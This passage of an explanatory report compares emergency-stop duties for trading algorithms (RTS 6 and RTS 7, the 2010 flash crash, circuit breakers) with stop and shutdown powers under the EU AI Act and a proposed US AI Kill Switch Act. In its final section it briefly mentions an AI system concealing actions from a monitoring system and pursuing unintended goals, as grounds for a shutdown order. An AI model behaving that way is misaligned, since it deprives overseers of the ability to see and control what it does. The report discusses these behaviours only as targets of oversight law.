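### Shutting down in an orderly way

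Article 14 places the kill functionality within a wider business continuity plan. The plan must cover failures such as the loss of systems, staff, premises, suppliers or data. It must include arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system, moving to a back-up site where appropriate, and training staff. The firm must review and test the plan every year.

The firm must also ensure that it can shut down an algorithm or system "without creating disorderly trading conditions". This appears to conflict with Article 12. A market maker that withdraws all its quotes at once meets the requirement to act "immediately" but takes liquidity out of the market, as happened during the 2010 flash crash. ESMA recognised the tension in its 2017 answer, which recommends "adequate and gradual procedures" around a button that stops everything.

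The two duties are compatible if the firm distinguishes harmful orders from harmless ones. Orders from a runaway algorithm are disorderly, so the firm should withdraw them at once. If it is shutting down a healthy system because of a power failure at its offices, it can first stop opening new positions, then reduce the size of its quotes and finally withdraw them. The decision is harder when a large market maker has a fault of unknown origin. It must then weigh the harm from faulty orders against the harm from removing good ones, usually with poor information. RTS 6 does not resolve this choice, and a firm cannot guarantee an orderly market when it does not control how other traders react. It can, however, plan partial stops in advance, by instrument, desk or venue.

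### Starting again

RTS 6 has fewer rules on restarting trading than on stopping it. Article 14 requires "a timely resumption" of trading where appropriate, but RTS 6 has no general list of conditions that a firm must meet first. Only the execution throttle has an express rule that a designated person must turn the system back on. A firm could therefore cancel all its orders in an emergency and resume trading a minute later, before anyone has found the fault.

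Apart from the fault itself, the most likely problem is that the algorithm restarts with the wrong information. In the invented order from the beginning, an algorithm had to buy 100,000 shares in pieces of 500. Suppose it has bought 20,000 when the firm stops it, and three more child orders execute before the cancellations take effect. If it restarts from its old count, it buys another 80,000 and ends up with 101,500. An algorithm may also treat its cancelled orders as still open and wait for executions that never come.

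Before a restart, the firm should correct the algorithm's record of its orders and positions, using figures from the venues. It should also check for orders that were not cancelled, such as those in closed markets. The conformance tests under RTS 7 must cover recovery after a disconnection, including resuming trading during the day, so members can rehearse at least the technical part of a restart. Lower limits for the first hour, like those for a new algorithm, would reduce the damage if the repair failed.

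### Testing the stop under load

A firm is most likely to need its kill functionality when its systems are busiest, and Article 10 addresses this in the annual stress test. The firm must test that its trading systems and the procedures and controls in Articles 12 to 18, including the kill functionality, can withstand higher order flows or market stress. It must run tests at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period, without affecting live trading. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA accepts that a full trading cycle is harder to simulate than a flood of messages, and asks for "a reasonable level of assurance" that the systems could cope with the doubled volume.

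Article 10 does not specify the period over which to count messages, and the choice of period can change the test considerably. Suppose a firm handled 20 million messages on its busiest day, over eight and a half hours of trading. That averages about 650 a second, so a test at double the day's volume could run at only 1,300 a second. If the firm's busiest single second had 10,000 messages, a test at double that rate would run at 20,000 a second. The second test is much more informative about a runaway algorithm, which sends messages in bursts. RTS 7 avoids the ambiguity for venues by requiring capacity for twice the highest number of messages per second in the past five years.

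Doubling the peak of a quiet half-year may also produce an easy test. A firm could pass by showing that its systems keep running at the higher load, without trying to stop them. It would learn more by triggering the kill functionality mid-test and measuring how long it takes until no simulated orders remain open. A good time to do this would be after a change to the logic of the kill switch, which ESMA lists among the reasons to consider retesting.

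### Clients' orders and other companies' algorithms

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel the orders of its clients with direct electronic access as well as its own. Article 21 also requires a broker to be able to stop the flow of orders from its clients, and to suspend or withdraw a client's access if continued access would be inconsistent with the broker's rules for orderly trading. To halt a client's trading completely, the broker must both cancel the orders already in the book and stop new ones from arriving.

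The European Commission also requires some of these stops to be automatic. The broker's systems must block or cancel orders that exceed its risk thresholds, orders for instruments the client may not trade, and algorithmic orders from people without authorisation. Each client and each of its trading desks and traders must have a unique code. If a client passes its access on to its own clients, the broker must be able to tell their order flows apart, although it need not know who they are. It can then stop one flow without stopping the others.

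The clearing firm that guarantees a member's trades may also be able to stop the member's trading. Eurex gives clearing members a stop button to limit their exposure in an emergency. A client with a faulty algorithm may therefore be stopped by its own staff, its broker, a clearing firm or the venue, but each of them sees only part of the client's trading. A client that uses two brokers can keep trading through the second after the first has cut it off.

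When another company supplies the algorithm, the person who can switch it off may not work for the firm. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, the firm remains fully responsible for software and hardware that it buys or outsources. When ESMA (2026) announced its supervisory briefing, it named outsourcing as one of the areas where national supervisors' practices had diverged. In the briefing, ESMA expects contracts to give the firm an "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or terminate algorithmic trading, without depending on the provider's consent or intervention.

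This is stricter than ESMA's general approach to outside systems. Elsewhere in the briefing, ESMA allows a firm that cannot meet a technical requirement itself to rely on a contract in which the provider promises compliance. A provider's promise to stop the algorithm when asked would not be enough. The stricter standard is justified, since the firm may need to stop the algorithm when the provider's support desk is closed or the provider disagrees that anything is wrong.

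If the firm has a contractual right to suspend the algorithm, its staff also need a practical way to do so. If the algorithm runs on the provider's computers but its orders pass through the firm's own gateway, staff can block them there. If the orders go straight from the provider to the venue, the firm needs access to the venue's mass-cancel function or control of a block on the provider's system. It also needs its own copy of the order records. Otherwise it could stop the algorithm and still have open orders that only the provider can identify.

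## The flash crash of May 2010 and halts imposed by trading venues

When one firm stops its own trading in an emergency, the rest of the market can usually carry on. If many firms stop at once, anyone who still needs to trade may find nobody to trade with. This happened in the United States during the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The best-known example of a stop that seems to have helped came that same afternoon, when a futures exchange paused trading in its main contract for five seconds and prices then began to recover.

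The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, wrote the main account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), within five months of the crash. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

### The fall in futures and the five-second pause

Share prices had already fallen that day as investors worried about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Selling the contracts protected the fund company against a fall in the shares it owned. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

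The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 had traded, and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 had traded. This normally keeps a large order in proportion to the market, but it fails when volume is high and few people want to buy. Fast traders bought contracts from the algorithm and resold them within seconds, often to one another, and every resale added to the volume. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

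The algorithm sold its first 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes and all 75,000 in about 20. In an earlier large sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. By 2:45 p.m., buy orders in the order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

In an account published by the SEC, CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, said that several traders then sold 1,100 contracts in half a second and the price fell by 12.75 points. The price fell about 1.2% on sales of roughly $58 million (both figures are calculated here). The last six points of the fall took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which become active orders to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to activate the next stop order.

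CME had a safeguard, called Stop Logic, against such chains. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that it pauses trading if stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini price by more than six points. At 2:45:28 p.m. it paused the market for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but none could execute. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price, as it does at the beginning of each trading day.

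According to testimony from CME Group, the E-mini reopened at around 1,056.50 and then rose by more than 40 points. By 3:08 p.m. it had almost returned to its level before the fall. Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared for a joint meeting that month also show the rebound starting from the pause.

The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, although prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned without it. The fall seems to have ended because buyers came back, since the large seller's algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while the price was rising. The five-second pause was barely long enough for a person to read a screen, but it was a thousand times as long as the last chain of stop orders, and it gave automated systems time to send new orders to buy.

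### The collapse in individual shares

While futures recovered, the prices of many individual shares kept falling. The staff report attributes this largely to the firms that normally stood ready to buy them. Many had systems that automatically paused trading when prices moved by more than a set amount, so that staff could decide whether it was safe to continue. Some then resumed trading at worse prices or in smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely.

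Each firm had sensible reasons to stop trading. The price data might have been wrong, losses might have been approaching the firm's limits, or the exchanges might later have cancelled some of its trades. But sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from small investors.

In a hypothetical market, ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares at close to €10, and an investor wants to sell 3,000. If one firm has paused, the others can still buy 9,000 shares and the investor gets a normal price. If all ten pause after a 5% fall and only two have returned when the investor sells, those two buy 2,000 shares and the remaining 1,000 go to whoever else has an order in the book, however low the price.

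On 6 May the only bids left were sometimes stub quotes, which market makers entered at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a formal duty to quote without expecting anyone to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to Nautilus, while Procter & Gamble dropped from around $60 to $39. Stub quotes also affected purchases, and some Apple shares traded at nearly $100,000 each.

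Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the earlier price. People who had sold shares for a cent had their trades cancelled, but someone who had sold Procter & Gamble shares at a third below their earlier price did not.

The New York Stock Exchange's attempt to slow trading may also have added to the falls. A CME Group analysis looked at Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M. The exchange put all three into a slower trading mode between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36, but brokers sent orders to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15 and Accenture at 2:47:54, when futures had been rising for about two minutes. The slower trading mode does not explain 3M's low, which came at 2:45:47, before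 the exchange had slowed any of the three.

CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, for a known time, and collected orders for a common restart. It covered the whole market for the E-mini, which traded only at CME. The firms' separate pauses began and ended at different times and removed mainly buyers, while sellers could still trade with whoever remained. The staff report similarly concluded that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but that a market can run out of liquidity if many withdraw together. RTS 6 requires each firm to plan its shutdown so that it does not create disorder, but no firm can see how many others are about to stop trading.

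### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010) responded to the staff report the next day and played down the mutual fund company's role. The 75,000 contracts the company sold were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while its algorithm was running. It made less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, and did more than half its selling as the market rose.

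The exchange had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures are compatible with the staff report. The algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its trades would make up only 4.5% of current volume.

A share of volume is also a poor measure of selling pressure when fast traders are reselling the same contracts to each other. Kirilenko and colleagues examined transaction records for every E-mini account from 3 to 6 May and found that the combined net holdings of intermediaries, who buy and resell within the day, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The mutual fund company had sold nearly six times as many by 2:45 p.m., so other investors had to buy most of them, and they did so only at much lower prices. This supports the staff report's view that the sale was too fast for the market, but it is not independent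 confirmation, because the staff based part of their account on an early version of this research and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

The study also found that high-frequency traders in the E-mini followed the same trading pattern during the fall as on the previous three days, which complicates the idea that they fled. Slower market makers did change their pattern. Futures buyers seem to have run short mainly because intermediaries limited how much they would hold. The evidence that firms switched off their own trading systems is stronger for individual shares.

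Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen offer another explanation in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrageurs normally connect markets by buying where a price is low and selling where it is high. When someone sells futures heavily in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy them and sell a fund in New York that holds the same shares, so the Chicago seller in effect reaches buyers in both places. If this link weakens, the seller depends on local buyers alone (Menkveld 2017). Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence that this happened on 6 May "suggestive". In an article for his business school, Yueshen described the mutual fund company as a victim of the crash. A weak link would help explain why the price fell so far, but the speed of the sale would still matter, because a slower algorithm would have relied less on arbitrageurs and given other buyers more time to arrive.

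Almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with 22 counts of fraud, market manipulation and other offences. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included using algorithms for spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they execute. Such orders can make other traders believe that many people want to sell. Sarao had placed thousands of them in the E-mini shortly before the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

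The staff report had not mentioned him. His plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not how far they moved the price on 6 May. The orders may have discouraged some buyers before the steepest part of the fall, but the sale of 75,000 contracts was real and seems to have put more pressure on the price.

These disputes do little to change the explanation for the collapse in individual shares. Whatever started the fall, the same price moves triggered many firms' safeguards, which removed buyers from the market at the same time.

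### What EU venues must be able to do

Article 48 of MiFID II requires trading venues to have several ways of stopping orders or trading, and RTS 7 adds the details. Some of these powers affect a single order or firm, while others affect everyone trading an instrument.

| Tool | When the venue can use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting orders | An order exceeds preset price or volume thresholds or is clearly erroneous | Many small faulty orders may pass |
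| Suspending a member's access | The venue decides to, or the member, its clearing firm, the clearing house or a supervisor asks for it | The member can still trade elsewhere |
| The venue's own kill function | The member cannot delete its orders, the book contains erroneous duplicates, or the venue or a supervisor has suspended the member | Completed trades remain |
| Circuit breaker | The price moves sharply on that market or a related one, or there is an emergency | Legitimate trading stops too |
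| Cancelling or correcting trades | Exceptional cases | Traders may already have hedged the trades |

Someone outside the firm can operate the venue's kill function, unlike the firm's own. During Knight's malfunction, the New York Stock Exchange noticed the problem within minutes and reportedly called the firm several times. A venue with the powers in RTS 7 could suspend such a member on its own initiative and then cancel its open orders. But RTS 7 only requires venues to have this ability and does not specify when they must use it. An exchange cannot easily tell whether a large market maker is trading heavily because of a fault or for a good reason, and if it wrongly suspends the firm, it removes a buyer when the market may need one.

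Circuit breakers avoid this problem because the venue does not have to decide who is at fault. RTS 7 requires venues to operate mechanisms that automatically halt or constrain trading at all times during trading hours. The venue must test them before use and periodically afterwards, and have a procedure for overriding their settings by hand. Under Article 48, the settings must take into account the liquidity of each kind of instrument, how the market works and the types of users. A 5% fall in five minutes would be extraordinary for a large company's shares, but a small company's shares might fall that far after one modest sale.

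The EU changed these rules in its recent review of MiFID II. The original wording, available on the British government's legislation website as *Regulated Markets*, let venues halt trading after a significant price movement. Venues must now also be able to halt or constrain trading in emergencies, according to PwC Legal. For example, a venue could use this power if a cyberattack corrupted its price data, without waiting for a large price move. *Directive (EU) 2024/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also requires venues to publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their main settings. If a venue fails to halt disorderly trading after a large price move, the national supervisor may intervene. The directive entered into force on 28 March 2024, and member states had until 29 September 2025 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's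 *Directive 2024/790* (2024).

The technical rules have changed more slowly. In April 2025 ESMA published a draft called RTS 7a, which would replace RTS 7 and add rules on circuit breakers. RegAlert's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) notes that the draft would also align the rules with DORA, the EU's law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers* reported that ESMA wanted venues to set their circuit breakers in more similar ways, and that the European Commission had three months to decide whether to endorse the draft. The Commission has since acted on the part of the same ESMA report about volume caps, but RTS 7 still appears to be in force.

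Article 48 also deals with shares that trade on several venues. A venue that is important for an instrument's liquidity must notify its supervisor when it halts trading, so that national supervisors can coordinate a response and decide whether other venues should halt too. This could prevent a repeat of what CME described, when trading slowed on the New York Stock Exchange and orders moved to venues with fewer buyers. But the procedure depends on officials contacting each other, so it is better suited to a disruption that lasts for hours than to one like the collapse in Accenture's price, which took seven seconds.

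Better data may help firms' systems react sooner. The EU is setting up consolidated tapes, which combine trading data from many venues into one stream. According to EU Monitor's copy of the new rules, this data includes the status of trading systems, including circuit breakers and halts. A market maker could then see automatically that a share had stopped trading on its main venue.

The power to cancel trades can cause firms to withdraw from the market. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at €4 during a crash and immediately sells 1,000 elsewhere at €9 as a hedge. If the first venue cancels the purchase but the sale stands, the firm owes 1,000 shares. If the price returns to €10 before the firm buys them, it loses €1,000 on trades that should have earned €5,000. A firm that fears this may stop buying when prices are lowest. In its response to the flash crash, CME Group asked regulators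 to set uniform standards in advance for cancelling trades. Clear rules would at least let a market maker work out which purchases were likely to stand.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, American exchanges introduced price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down. Each share may trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all the exchanges halt trading in that share for five minutes, so brokers can no longer send their orders to an exchange that is still open.

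The system faced a severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015. Before the stock market opened at 9:30 a.m., the E-mini had fallen to 5% below Friday's close, the lowest price its exchange allowed at that time, as the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records. The largest fund tracking the same index had fallen by more than 5%.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,278 halts followed, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. These products averaged more than three halts each, so for many of them one pause did not restore orderly trading. But 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

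The funds were vulnerable because market makers price a fund from the shares it holds, and can reduce their risk by trading those shares or a related future. That morning, safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares held by such funds from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening. The futures could not fall any further for a time, which would have made them less useful as a hedge. A cautious market maker would then offer only a very low price for the fund, or none. A five-minute halt in the fund did not solve this problem if the shares it held were still not trading when the fund reopened.

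Missing share prices cannot explain all of the volatility, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts, some of which may have prevented trades at prices as absurd as those of 2010. The National Law Review's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2016) noted that the SEC staff's account also pointed to the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. In 2017 the SEC's economists published a further analysis, by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, of how the share halts affected linked options and futures, but they described it as exploratory.

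The comparison with 2010 suggests that a halt works best when it covers everything traders need to set a price. CME's pause came close because it stopped the most heavily traded index future on its only venue while the shares behind the index were still trading. In 2015, exchanges halted hundreds of funds separately while many of the underlying shares had not yet started trading.

### Rushing to trade before a halt

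A circuit breaker can also cause the price move that triggers it. Suppose a share opens at €10.00 and the venue will halt trading at €9.50. When the price falls to €9.60, an investor who had planned to sell in the afternoon may sell immediately for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough investors do the same, they push the price down to €9.50. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it theoretically in 1994.

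In January 2016 the Chinese stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in a main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On both 4 and 7 January, a 5% fall triggered the first halt, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading.

This fits the magnet effect, because after the first halt investors knew a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. But it does not prove the rule caused the falls. Prices had already dropped 5% for other reasons, and people often sell faster in a falling market even when no halt is near. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare similar falls with and without a nearby threshold, and such large falls are rare.

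The length of the halt probably matters a great deal. An investor might accept a poor price to avoid being unable to trade until tomorrow, but would hardly do so to avoid a five-second wait. A wider gap between two thresholds also gives investors less reason to rush after the first halt. Keeping the exact settings secret might help too, but it would make it harder for market makers to plan for a halt. The new EU rule is a compromise, since venues must publish the principles behind their settings but need not publish every figure.

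The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for automated systems to send orders but too short for any firm to find a software fault. If a faulty algorithm caused the price move, it will still be running when the market reopens unless its owner or the venue has stopped it separately.

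## Stop duties in AI law compared with the trading rules

EU trading law lets both the firm and the trading venue stop a faulty algorithm. The systems covered by the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) usually have no venue between them and the people they affect. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

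The Act's stop duty applies only to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, sorting emergency calls and managing electricity or water supplies.

### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 14(4)(e) requires that they can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that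 brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

The AI Act's stop duty is qualified. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the abilities in Article 14(4) are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could reasonably leave a stop button out of a program that ranks applicants once a day, because a recruiter can ignore the list. Leaving one out of a system that adjusts the pressure in a gas network every second would be much harder to justify. RTS 6 also lets firms adapt some arrangements to their size and complexity, but Article 12, which requires the power to cancel orders, has no such exception.

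Article 14(3) also lets the provider either build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to put in place. The provider of the gas system might supply a button, or instruct the deployer to install a switch that disconnects the system from the valves. The switch works only if the deployer installs it and someone is near it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone who needed a manager's permission to press the stop button would hardly have the necessary authority. Article 26 therefore seems stricter here than RTS 6, which requires that risk staff can challenge a trader but not that they can overrule one. The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and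 inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This is an express duty to stop, whereas Article 12 of RTS 6 requires only the ability to stop.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). RTS 6 will have applied for almost ten years by December 2027.

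### Why trading is not on the high-risk list

Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes two financial uses, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include trading, though the list is reviewed annually. ESMA explains in its 2026 briefing that a trading algorithm that meets the Act's definition of an AI system must comply with the parts of the Act that apply to it, which are currently few. The Act's transparency duties apply to systems meant to interact directly with people, so they might cover a chatbot that takes clients' orders but would not cover an algorithm that only exchanges messages with a venue. ESMA expects firms to include any AI Act duties in the governance arrangements they already need under RTS 6.

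The annual review seems unlikely to add trading to the list. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the areas already in Annex III and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses listed there. The main harms from faulty trading are financial losses and disorderly markets, which do not fit these conditions well. The Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to add trading, and they have little reason to while MiFID II imposes more detailed controls.

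The two bodies of law overlap when a bank uses AI for something on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring. Under Article 26, a financial institution that complies with the governance rules in financial law is treated as having met the Act's duty to monitor the system. The legislators were evidently willing to rely on existing financial rules to meet some of the Act's requirements.

### The two regimes side by side

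| Question | Trading rules (RTS 6 and RTS 7) | AI Act rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop? | The firm; compliance staff need access to the kill functionality or constant contact with someone who has it | The people the deployer assigns to oversight, with means the provider built or specified |
| What can they stop? | Any or all unexecuted orders, and separately the algorithm | The system's operation |
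| How fast? | Cancellation "immediately"; alerts within five seconds | No stated time |
| What state must follow? | No disorderly trading conditions | A "safe state", which the Act does not define |
| Which automatic limits apply? | Limits on price, size, messages, repeated executions and exposure | No list; general duties to reduce risks and make systems robust |
| How can they trace an action? | Each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | Automatic logs of events, generally without a duty to link each action to a person |
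| What must they test? | Behaviour, communication with the venue, and the controls at twice the peak load | Performance against measures set in advance; no express test of the stop |
| Can an outsider halt it? | The venue can suspend the firm and cancel its orders | Authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system |

The most important difference is that RTS 6 requires automatic limits that work before anyone has reacted, while the stop in Article 14 of the AI Act depends on a person. Article 9 of the Act does require providers to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, so a provider that knows its system can do harm faster than anyone could react should arguably build in automatic limits. But the Act leaves each provider to decide whether its system needs such limits and where to set them.

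Some AI Act rules go further than the trading rules. Article 12 of RTS 6 has no counterpart to the power to reverse an output, because a completed trade binds someone else. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions. Staff can do this when they have minutes to examine one match, but they could not do it for thousands of orders a second, which is why the trading rules rely on limits.

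The outside powers also differ in speed. A national authority that finds a high-risk system non-compliant can set a deadline for correcting, withdrawing or recalling it, and the longest deadline under Article 79 is 15 working days. That timescale suits a medical device with a design fault but is too slow for a system that is already causing damage.

### A safe state and an orderly market

The words "safe state" and the trading rules' requirement to shut down "without creating disorderly trading conditions" seem to address the same problem, which is that the stop itself could do harm. The comparison works well when other people depend on the system. Suppose an AI system sorts a control room's emergency calls by urgency. At busy times 600 calls arrive an hour, and the staff can sort only 200 an hour by hand. If they press the stop button then, 200 callers will be waiting after 30 minutes. That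 result is not safe, even though the software halted as intended.

A market maker that withdraws its quotes creates a similar gap for anyone who still needs to trade. In both cases, the organisation should arrange a replacement before it stops, by calling in more staff or reducing its quotes gradually. But if the system is classifying heart attacks as minor complaints, even a long queue may be better than leaving the system on. A large market maker with a fault of unknown origin faces a similar choice.

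The comparison is weaker on whether a safe stop can be tested in advance. Engineers usually think of a safe state as a condition of the machine, such as a lift that stops and holds its car in place, and a designer can specify and test that beforehand. An orderly market depends on what hundreds of other traders do, so no firm can test for it alone. AI systems could have the same problem. If ten control rooms bought the same system and all stopped it after the same fault, none could pass its calls to a neighbour. Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to consider the effect of many users stopping a system at once.

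The second weakness is that a halt does not undo what a system has already done and may leave other actions unfinished. A trading firm that cancels its orders still holds its positions. If an employer stops a hiring program after it has wrongly rejected 400 applicants, those people remain rejected until someone reviews their cases, and another 50 rejection e-mails may be waiting in a queue. Article 12 deals with unfinished actions directly by requiring firms to cancel open orders. Article 14 is less clear, because the word "safe" could cover unfinished actions, but a provider might also argue that its system is safe once it has stopped making decisions.

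### What takes the place of RTS 6 in AI law

Article 17 of MiFID II is about as general as Article 14 of the AI Act. RTS 6 supplies the binding details for Article 17, whereas the AI Act leaves such details mainly to harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may choose another method but must then show that it meets the requirement.

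The standards are late. The Commission originally asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and it gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. One of the planned standards covers logging, transparency and human oversight. As of the start of December 2026, no harmonised standard on human oversight appears to have taken legal effect.

Article 96 also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. It does not appear to have adopted final guidelines on human oversight either. Such guidelines would not bind courts or providers, so they would resemble ESMA's briefings more than RTS 6. The closest equivalent to RTS 6 would be "common specifications", which the Commission may adopt under Article 41 if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards. A provider that did not follow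 them would have to justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

Even good standards will probably be less specific than RTS 6. The Commission could require every algorithmic trading firm to set price limits because all their orders have prices. A standard on human oversight has to suit AI used in hiring, gas networks and emergency calls, which have no common unit of action. A deadline in seconds or a maximum number of actions would make more sense in standards for individual industries than in one standard for all of them.

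### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which other companies build into many products. Article 55 imposes extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failure could cause large-scale harm. These providers must assess and reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

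An executive of the software company ThoughtSpot correctly points out in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that Article 55 contains no "red button", but leaves out Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

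The Commission's power is closer to a product recall than to an emergency stop. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. Withdrawal affects whether a provider offers a model on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could use it against a model that a company runs only internally. A recall could not erase copies that people had already downloaded.

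### The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a more direct proposal, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsor's 13 July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US Congress, 2026).

The bill would make the Department of Homeland Security require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a system from producing outputs, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could change these definitions by regulation and would have to update them every year.

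Suspending one account or pattern of use is the bill's equivalent of cancelling selected orders. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, from slowing the system or disabling one capability to moving its users to a back-up or an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version is sensible only if someone has checked that version, since Knight's staff spread the fault by restoring old code. The bill itself sets no automatic limits.

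The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this and report to Congress.

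A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. A company that used its full 48 hours might wait seven days for a first decision. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is nearly 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. For one earning $20 billion a year, it is little more than a third of the daily average. A very large company might therefore find it cheaper in the short run to pay than to comply, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

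Lieu says the power is for slowing or shutting down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill's wording is broader in some ways. It covers incidents in which unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also covers concealing an action from a monitoring system and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, even if they cause no damage. This lets the department act before a disaster, but read literally, the wording could also cover fairly trivial misbehaviour. Only the requirement of proportionate action would then prevent an excessive order.

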